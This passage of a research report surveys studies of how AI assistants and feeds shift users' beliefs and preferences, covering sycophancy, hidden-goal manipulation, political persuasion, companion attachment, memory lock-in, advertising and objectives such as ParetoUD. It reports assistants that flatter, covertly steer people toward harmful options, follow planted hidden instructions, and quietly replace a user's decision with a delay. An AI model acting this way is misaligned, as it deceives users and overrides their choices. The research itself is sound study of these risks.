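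Those tests included GPT-4o and other models that companies have since replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a newer Anthropic analysis of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality.

The 51% and 9% figures don't show that sycophancy fell, because Cheng and colleagues chose cases in which approval was probably wrong, while Anthropic counted all kinds of requests for guidance, including many where there was nothing to flatter. Even tests of the same models can give different results. A benchmark that measures whether models give in when a user disputes a fact ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, while another that measures flattery of the user's self-image ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic.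 A company could therefore improve its score on one kind of sycophancy without reducing the other.

### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read one reply, which either approved of their behaviour or did not. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how the ratings of people who received sycophantic replies differed from those of the others.

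| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had views about them. Neither the warmth of the wording nor the label detectably changed these two results, so telling people that flattery comes from a machine may do little to protect them from it.

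These experiments compared sycophantic AI replies with critical ones. The difference they found may be because the sycophantic replies made people more sure of themselves, or because the critical ones made people doubt themselves more than they would have on their own. Either way, the difference matters to someone choosing which chatbot to build.

People trusted the sycophantic versions more and were more willing to use them again. In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher, and that these replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often. A participant who heard little about the other person's side might reasonably have concluded that he himself had done nothing wrong.

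Most of this is a change in belief. A man who decides he was right has less reason to apologise, even if he cares about the friendship as much as before. Wanting to return to the flattering chatbot is closer to a preference, but Cheng and colleagues asked people only what they intended to do, and asked them right after one conversation.

### Assistants with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistants on 233 people and gave some of the assistants a hidden goal. Each participant read about an imaginary person with a problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work. The participant rated four possible solutions, one good and three harmful, then talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and rated the solutions again.

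All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and had information about the participant's personality. The neutral assistant tried to help. The manipulative one had instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

In the shopping problems, people moved to a harmful option in 61% of cases after talking to the manipulative assistant. With the neutral assistant, they did so in 28% of cases according to the paper's results, or 36% according to its abstract. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42% with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. The list of techniques didn't increase these shifts, so an operator with no expertise in psychology may be able to steer people just by telling a capable model what to promote. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, although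 some said they had noticed signs of another motive, especially in the shopping problems.

The ratings that Sabour and colleagues call preferences were judgments about what suited an imaginary person whose needs and budget the researchers had set. A participant who came to prefer the wrong fitness tracker may still want a cheap, reliable one and believe that this one qualifies. The emotional problems are closer to people's own values because they concern how a person should treat a friend or respond to criticism. But the participants' choices did not affect their own money or friendships, and the researchers did not check whether the new ratings lasted.

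### Political persuasion and writing help

Much larger experiments have tested whether chatbots can change political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after talking with a model that argued for one side.

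Larger models were more persuasive, as expected, but training and instructions made more difference. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and the best instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, although the most persuasive models also made more false claims. More than a third of the effect remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o.

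Giving a model information about the person it was talking to shifted opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average. This is consistent with the tests of digital twins, in which models with personal records still failed to predict most of how a person's answers differed from other people's. A model that can't predict those differences has little basis for tailoring its arguments. Personalisation may work better as predictions improve, or when models can draw on years of conversations instead of a short questionnaire.

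These experiments measure attitudes rather than preferences, and a person's attitudes can change while her preferences stay the same. For example, a tenant who has always wanted lower rents may start to support rent control after a chatbot tells her that the policy lowered rents in another city.

The same distinction applies when the influence is benign. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello et al., 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed conspiracy theories with 2,190 Americans who believed in them. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. They presumably cared about the truth throughout, which is why evidence could change their minds.

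Writing assistants can influence people less noticeably, because users think of the task as their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. One possible reason is that people partly infer their opinions from what they have just written, much as some Swedish voters defended survey answers they had never given. But the survey came straight after the writing, so the result doesn't show that the new opinions would last.

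### A month with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that ran longer than most in this area and measured something closer to a preference. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers used five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. They first found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, describing feelings or showing an interest in the user's life. They made the versions by adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and gave some of the chatbots access to earlier conversations.

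At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. They never rated the friendly versions as more helpful.

But people who talked to the friendly versions also became more attached to them. Over the month, they reported about six points more sadness at the end of conversations than people with the cold versions. At the end of the trial, they were about six points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, after the researchers adjusted for their initial interest. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, one conversation with a friendly version had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

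Of the experiments on chatbots discussed here, this one comes closest to showing preference shaping. The team randomly varied how friendly the chatbot was, and people who used friendlier versions came to want more AI companionship. They may simply have learned that a chatbot can be good company, which would be a change in belief. But they enjoyed the chatbot less and felt less understood as the weeks went by, which weakens that explanation. The team measured the new interest when the month ended, so it isn't clear how long it lasted. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot.

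For most people, enjoyment and attachment rose or fell together, but 23% became more attached while enjoying the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of dependency, though that is a strong word for someone who feels slightly sadder each Friday. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who use a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal. After a month, they found no effect of friendliness, good or bad, on emotional or social health.

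The attachment was greatest with moderately friendly chatbots, since the friendliest version put people off. On the team's scale, the friendliest version was at 1, the most appealing was at 0.5, and the typical commercial model released in 2025 was at about 0.3. Developers who made their models slightly friendlier would probably get more attachment. If they tested the change in a single conversation, they would find that users liked it, but if they tested it over a month, they would find that most of the extra appeal wore off.

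Some companion apps also try to keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that emotional appeals when a user says goodbye can prolong the conversation. A longer conversation doesn't show that the user wanted to stay, and someone who feels guilty about leaving may enjoy the extra minutes less than the rest of the conversation.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

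Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the team mostly looked for the potential for each of these.

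| Kind of potential | What to look for | A severe case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | The assistant could leave the user with false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands over moral judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on personal values | The user does this with many decisions in several parts of life |

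Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Each of the other two kinds had a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

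In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to. Claude gave them exact messages, including emojis, and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. People appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. This becomes a problem when the message doesn't express what the person feels or wants, and some people came back to say they regretted sending one, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself.

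Signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that someone had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. These figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. The team found no clear case of someone adopting a value judgement that was not their own. Of the three, this is the closest to a changed preference, but also the hardest to detect in a single conversation, because the person may not know it has happened.

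The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs were also rated better than average, while those in which people had acted and regretted it were rated much worse. The timing of the rating may explain the difference. A man who asks a chatbot to write a message to his ex-girlfriend will probably like it when he first reads it, but he may change his mind if she blocks him after he sends it. A company that trains its model on the first rating will treat the message as a success.

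This comparison can't show that users prefer disempowering replies, because nobody rated a different reply to the same question. People who want someone to agree with them may also give higher ratings in general. To look at training more directly, the team wrote 360 artificial requests designed to elicit disempowering replies, and used one of Anthropic's preference models (the company's term for a reward model) to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common, so training on this model's scores probably would neither cause such replies nor eliminate them.

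The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the most affected subjects. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or a different kind of user may have started leaving ratings.

The classifications are approximate. More than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the AI could easily have rated a moderate case as severe. The figures also cover only one company's product. They are good evidence that the problem exists and is concentrated in personal conversations, but weaker evidence of how common it is.

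### What changes when an assistant remembers

Stored memory lets an assistant use what someone said months ago. This saves people from repeating themselves, but it can also give the assistant more information to use in flattering them. Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that a stored profile of the user can make a model agree with that user more. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed it, but it did make people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend.

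An assistant that remembers its users could also hold them to what they used to want. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls it "relational schema lock-in" when an assistant uses its picture of a user to resist a new instruction. In one test, six models each spent ten rounds talking to a simulated executive about the dismissal of an employee. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the view they had reached together, such as an offer to rehire the employee. GPT-5.5 wrote the letter in all 45 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in four and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote every letter.

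Questioning a sudden change of mind can be helpful, and a good human assistant might do it too. Changing the user's decision without mentioning it is harder to defend. In a second scenario, the user decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, nine provided that email, 45 withheld it, and 36 provided one that replaced the decision with a pause or delay.

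Yang then tested how 360 people reacted to an assistant whose replies were prewritten. Everyone first worked with the assistant on a letter supporting an imaginary investment, and later chose to withdraw from it and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. Forty-five people sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. This group felt no more pressure from the assistant than people who had received the letter they asked for. When the assistant openly questioned the decision, only about half of the participants sent a letter, but all of those letters were cancellations.

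The stakes were imaginary, which probably made people careless. Many also had no firm wish to cancel, since 43% of those who got the right letter later said they would rather suspend the investment. Yang tested memory within one long conversation, so it is uncertain whether memory stored over months has the same effect. If it does, an assistant could create mild lock-in without anyone intending it. A user who once asked for help becoming a vegetarian might keep getting vegetarian menus after changing her mind, and the menus would look like ordinary good service.

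### What changes when an assistant carries advertising

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users. It said the ads would be clearly labeled, appear below the answers and not influence them. Anthropic said the following month that it would keep Claude free of advertising. Even if the ads don't influence the answers, a company that sells advertising earns more when people use its assistant more often, so it has a reason to encourage the kind of attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured.

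If the separation failed, the effects could be large. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as effective when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had significantly less influence.

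An assistant could also pass on someone else's sales pitch. Many assistants look up documents before they answer, and *The Illusion of Choice* tested one with planted sources and hidden instructions to present the evidence selectively. This assistant reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points.

These effects do not require a change in what people want. An investor who picks the worse fund still wants the higher return and could discover the mistake by comparing the two funds. The effects of a month of friendly conversation are harder to check because there is no equivalent comparison to make. The chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment also raised the share of good choices by more than 20 points when it promoted the better fund. The same model gave good or bad advice depending on which fund the people who set it up had told it to promote.

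## What a system could aim at instead

An operator that wants to serve its users may still not know which of their preferences to follow. In the 2024 paper that introduced the DR-MDP, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food.

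The assistant can refuse, following the decision she made while thinking about her health, or place the order, following what she wants now. It may be unable to tell from her wording whether she is giving in to the craving she wanted protection from or has recovered and changed her mind for good reasons.

Training the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction makes things worse. It might learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat badly and feel fine about it, which would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

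The paper compares eight objectives. Three of them, the real-time, final-reward and myopic objectives, can reward a system for changing people, as Bob's case and the clickbait example showed. The other five are attempts to do better.

### Serving the person who gave the first instruction

The initial-reward objective scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start, θ₀:

U_initial = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1

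The advantage of aiming to satisfy a person's initial preferences is that the system can't raise its score by making the person easier to please, because their later opinions don't count. Alice's assistant would refuse the fast food and have no reason to soothe her. Some AI training resembles this, since engineers may train a reward model on feedback people gave at one time and then optimise a system against it for much longer.

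However, the objective can cause lock-in. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when he starts using the system, it will keep showing him the videos. If he later loses interest, it will try to convert him back, because he would have wanted that when he started. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then encourages them, although he might have come to question them himself. Asking people again what they want every few months may not help, since someone the system has kept from changing will probably give the same answers.

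A system can also lock in preferences by blocking new experiences. In another of the paper's examples, a robot helps a player in a cooking game where doing a task makes her enjoy it more. At first she cares only about delivering soup. If she put an onion in a pot, she would start to like that too and deliver less soup, so the robot stands in her way.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life, want something else, and score each further step as a poet at −10. The initial-reward objective still favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, because that is what he wanted at the start.

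One could defend the assistant, since Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway. Many people think an ambition can be worth some unhappiness. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the formula would give the same score however miserable the later Derek became.

Writers on the long-term future originally used "lock-in" to describe whole societies. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that lock-in could happen through a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, influence them, and then learn from the result. It reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. These drops fit the hypothesis, but they could also occur because a new version attracts different users or encourages different uses. The figures also can't show whether a system has kept any one person's beliefs from changing, because a population could converge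 on the same beliefs while each person's beliefs changed a great deal.

### Serving the person as they would have been

The natural-shifts objective allows for the fact that people change anyway. It scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing:

U_natural = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

If Alice would have relaxed about food after a year without an assistant, the assistant should become less strict about it too, which removes one source of lock-in. But Derek would have kept his ambition if nobody had pushed him, so the objective still favours making him a poet.

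It also fails in the clickbait example. Without clickbait, the trusting reader would have kept trusting the site, so the objective scores each headline as if she still did. At the click rates used earlier (70% for clickbait and 50% for sober headlines), ten steps of constant clickbait score 7 points and ten steps of sober headlines score 5. In reality, the clickbait would get only half as many clicks.

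The constrained real-time objective goes further and forbids influence altogether. The system maximises the score the person gives at each moment, but only among policies that meet a condition:

maximise Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), subject to P(course of θ | π) = P(course of θ | π_noop)

This condition is safe for Bob and Derek by definition. But the probabilities have to match exactly, and almost anything a feed or chatbot does will change them a little. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets the condition is to do nothing. The condition would also rule out a French tutor making her pupils keener on French.

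### Choosing one self, or satisfying them all

A designer who is confident about which version of a person has the best judgement can use the privileged-reward objective, which scores everything by that version, θ*:

U_privileged = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*)

The designer could choose an ideal self. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This seems appealing for Alice, because a well-informed Alice would know whether one burger matters. But nobody can ask the well-informed Alice, so the designer has to guess what she would say, and the guess will reflect the designer's views about food and health. Choosing the right self also doesn't rule out unwanted influence. If the designer privileges the ambitious Derek, the assistant makes him a poet, and he is then no longer the ambitious Derek.

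Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between selves. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score expected from a policy π when the person in state θ judges every step. The policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every state θ that the person could reach

The designer picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy would suit one version of the person better without suiting another worse. Unlike the constrained objective, this allows influence that every version would welcome. For example, Diana's AI trainer could send her a weekly reminder to stretch if both the tired and the energised Diana rated it above being left alone.

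The drawback is that a single objecting self can veto any action. The tired Diana dislikes being nudged to exercise, so the trainer doesn't nudge her. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test, and they expect ParetoUD would often recommend it in practice.

A change that seems bad can also pass ParetoUD. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and thinks he should drink two. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so he now drinks two. Every version of Charlie rates drinking two units above drinking one, so the policy passes. But the score Charlie gives his own situation at the time falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target. The test takes into account how much each version of him thinks he should drink, but not whether he would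 like to become more anxious.

The table shows what a system would do under each objective if it met Bob before he had seen the videos and Diana while she was tired.

| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek | Trusting reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait |
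| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone | Shows ordinary news |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone | Shows ordinary news |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that a system following it would often do nothing. Better data would not solve this, for the same reason it would not settle Bob's case.

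This is a strong result against using any of these formulas everywhere, but a few invented cases can't show how often each would go wrong in practice. A designer could also use different objectives for different products. An app for people who want to stop smoking can reasonably favor the preferences its users had when they installed it. That choice is harder to justify for a general assistant, which may help the same person with food, friendships and politics. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

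### Predicting and penalising shifts

Carroll and colleagues had tried a more practical approach in their 2022 paper on recommender systems, a four-step method for estimating preference shifts before deployment.

1. Train a model on logs of what an existing feed offered and what people chose. The model estimates each person's changing preferences from these choices.
2. Use the model to simulate the same people using a new feed. It predicts a choice, adds it to the person's history, updates the estimated preferences and repeats.
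3. Compare the predicted preferences with two baselines that the designers consider fairly safe. One is the person's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences they would develop if the feed picked items at random.
4. Train the new feed to score well by the person's current preferences and by both baselines, so that it loses points for moving people towards things they would not otherwise have liked.

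The researchers tested this on simulated users, whom they had designed to become more predictable when they had certain tastes. A feed that planned ahead therefore had an incentive to shift users toward those tastes. The table shows average total scores over a session, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Feed | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
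| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The feed that planned ahead without a penalty got the most engagement, but it showed people content that was worthless by their initial preferences. The penalty largely fixed this. These results come from training directly on the simulated users. A real company would want to avoid training directly on its users because an untested feed could harm them. When the researchers trained the feeds on the learned model instead, the penalised feed still did far better, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36.

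The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised feed was trained to maximise it. Engagement fell by about 30%, a loss the paper calls slight but few companies would accept voluntarily. The method also needs a correct account of how people choose between items, and real people's tastes may depend on much more than what a feed shows them. The 2022 demonstration showed that an operator could in principle estimate and limit such shifts, but not that anyone could do so with real users.

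Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, agreed that recommenders should be penalised for the wrong kind of preference shift but criticised the use of a random feed as the standard for natural change. Some people welcome the changes a recommender causes, and a penalty based on a random feed would treat a welcome new love of opera and an unwelcome gambling habit as the same kind of departure.

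### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin suggest finding out people's meta-preferences instead, meaning their preferences about their own preferences, and distinguish several kinds. A person can dislike enjoying a certain film, as with a guilty pleasure, but not want to stop enjoying it. A person can also want to have a different preference in future. One of the pair dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. People also have preferences about what changes their preferences. The same man might be happy to learn to like mushrooms on a cookery course but object to an app that slipped them into his recommended recipes.

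If a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could ask them before showing it. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it. A system could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether it is right.

Meta-preferences could solve Alice's problem. When she first asks her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, it could ask how she wants to be able to change that rule. She might say that she must repeat any request to change it the next morning. The assistant would then not need to decide which of her conflicting preferences is the real one, because she has chosen the procedure herself. One evening she may want to abolish the waiting period too, but she would at least have to reconsider the rule openly instead of just ordering a burger.

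The main weakness, which Ashton and Franklin acknowledge, is that a system could change the meta-preferences themselves. For example, an assistant could soothe Alice until she no longer minds eating badly. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they leave open how easily a system could change meta-preferences.

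Operators can't replace asking users with closer study of their behaviour. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that the signals recommenders rely on reveal little about which desires people endorse. A typical ranking formula adds up the chances that a user will like, comment on or share a post, and the time she is likely to spend on it. A woman who is proud of her interest in astronomy and one who is ashamed of her interest in celebrity gossip may produce the same numbers. Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves, provided that users can control the system and learn why it recommended something. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a related criticism of personalised assistants, which aim at a user's current inferred preferences and so don't allow for change.

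Basing recommendations on what people say they would ideally want seems to help them, at least in the short term. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 6,488 people got personalised recommendations based on either their actual preferences or their ideal ones. Those based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and were more likely to think their time was well spent. This is good evidence that the feed people click on most can differ from the one they think is best for them. It doesn't show whether months of recommendations based on ideal preferences would bring people's actual preferences closer to their ideals.

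### Limits on how far a system may move people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. Their system would estimate a person's well-being and try to improve it, but only by means that respect five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
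| Inner coherence | Little conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values | Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh |
| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't reject the result at the end | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow | expected error at t + 1 ≤ error at t |
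| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps more options open when it is less sure what the person wants | None given |

Here *τ* is the whole course of the interaction, *D_coh* measures conflict between layers of preference, and *D_refl* measures the person's regret at the end. Δ(t) is the distance between the person's average preferences with the system and under the baseline. The discount γ can give later conflicts less weight. Someone has to set the limits ε, B and δ_max.

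The constraints work better together than separately. If the assistant soothed Alice, the result would pass the test of reflective endorsement, because she would be content at the end. But the change in her could exceed the limit on influence if the baseline is life without the assistant. The assistant would also break the rule on factual errors if it soothed her by misleading her about the risks of her diet.

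The baseline can vary with the product. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for educational software it might be a human tutor, which would allow much more influence than a baseline of no teaching. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly in some cases, such as addiction, where leaving someone alone may do more harm than influencing them.

The limit on influence has a gap because it compares averages. Suppose a feed is equally likely to push a moderate to the far left or the far right. If the formula represents opinions as points on a line, the average stays in the middle, so the feed passes even though it is certain to make this person an extremist. Comparing the whole range of outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence already does, would fix this.

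A more basic problem is that Kanwal and Tran leave open almost everything that would decide a real case, including how to measure conflict and regret, how much of each to allow, and which baseline to use. They acknowledge this and describe these as research questions. They also call the constraints meta-preferences, but designers would choose them for everyone. Someone who wants a system to change her quickly, such as a smoker desperate to quit, might find the speed limit unhelpful.

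### What users must do to steer a feed

If operators keep optimising for engagement, users may still be able to train the system themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses game theory to analyse how hard this is. In the model, people decide deliberately whether to play or watch something, but impulse determines how long they continue. The algorithm optimises for long sessions and learns about each user from what she accepts and refuses.

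Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works. She also loves a singer whose songs distract her, and once she starts one, she listens for longer. The algorithm therefore prefers to offer the singer. She can refuse, which signals what she wants, but each refusal costs her some music she would have enjoyed. If calm music is worth *r_b* to her and the singer *r_a*, and most other users make the singer the default, then refusing is worthwhile only if the number of recommendations she looks ahead is greater than

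*r_b* / (*r_b* − *r_a*)

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, she must look more than 5 recommendations ahead to gain from refusing the singer. She loses 8 now and gains 2 each time afterwards, so she breaks even after four more recommendations. If the singer is worth 9.5, she must look more than 20 ahead. Users who are too short-sighted accept whatever the algorithm prefers, and Shirali describes them as ending up aligned to the algorithm. Refusing takes the most foresight when the tempting option is almost as good as the better one, which is also when giving in does the least harm each time.

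A button that lets users signal disinterest with a small loss of utility makes this easier, because she no longer has to refuse every song to send the signal. If pressing it lowers her utility by 1 and she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, how far ahead she must look falls from 5 to 3.5 in the first case. The model assumes that she knows what she wants and that it stays the same during the session, so it applies to protecting an existing preference and is of little use to someone whose preferences are changing.

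Many platforms already have "not interested" buttons, but people seldom use them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, say this is because the buttons take effort to use, their effects are hard to see, and feeds are so absorbing that people forget what they meant to watch. They built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks questions while people scroll. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension might suggest a preference for avoiding such clips. It then removes some videos, inserts others, and imitates clicks and viewing so that YouTube's algorithm picks up the preference.

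In a ten-day trial with fifteen people, some used the full extension, which prompted them to refine their preferences, while others had to set preferences and start the realignment themselves. People using the full version wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3% for the other group. They refined their preferences 11.5 times on average with the prompts and 0.14 times without them. Both groups found the software about equally easy to use.

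The sample is tiny, but the difference in refinements is so large that prompting probably mattered. This suggests that part of the burden Shirali describes is remembering to act, which a button alone can't relieve. The prompts may also have influenced people, since the extension suggested some of the preferences that it then served. Barua and colleagues describe preferences as emerging through reflection, so they would probably accept this. But an operator that wrote the suggestions could use them to steer people towards whatever it wanted to promote.

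### What designers have tried, and how to measure success

These proposals have been tested to very different degrees. Carroll and colleagues' five objectives exist only as formulas with worked examples, although some training methods resemble the initial-reward objective. Penalising shifts has worked on simulated users. Constructive Alignment has not been tested experimentally, and Shirali's analysis is purely theoretical. Only asking people what they would like to want has been tested with real users, in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment and in the *Compass* trial. Outside researchers ran *Compass* on YouTube's live feed, but YouTube's own objective stayed the same. In none of this work did a large platform adopt such an aim and measure what happened to its users' preferences.

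An operator that tried would need a measure of success other than engagement or satisfaction, since the soothed Alice would score well on both. Kanwal and Tran call for benchmarks that track effects on people's evaluations over long periods. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that systems often rely on a single measurement of people's preferences, while repeated measurements can show whether and how those preferences change. Researchers would also have to ask some questions twice within a few days, because people's answers vary even when their preferences don't.

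It would make sense to count two kinds of mistake by Alice's assistant: holding her to an old rule (lock-in) and giving in to a passing craving (regret). Suppose she asks for fast food on 20 evenings in a year and, a week after each request, says whether she stands by it. She stands by 8 and regrets 12. An assistant that always refuses makes 8 mistakes of the first kind, and one that always obeys makes 12 of the second. An assistant that asks her to confirm after half an hour might make fewer of both. Reporting the two counts separately would show whether a designer had reduced regret only by increasing lock-in.

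Her regrets are a fair measure only if the assistant hasn't changed what she regrets. To check this, the operator could randomly give some users an assistant that records their food orders but never comments on them. If users of the ordinary assistant ate just as badly but their regrets faded much faster, the assistant would probably be soothing them. The operator could then show them this comparison and ask whether they had wanted that kind of help.

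## What the law reaches

European law bans some kinds of manipulation by AI, and US juries have made companies pay for addictive design. It is less clear whether European or US law would cover the assistant described earlier, whose operator openly tunes it so that people come back every day. Suppose it says only true things, tells users that it adapts to them, and lets them leave whenever they like. After a year, a healthy 40-year-old user would rather talk to it in the evening than phone her sister.

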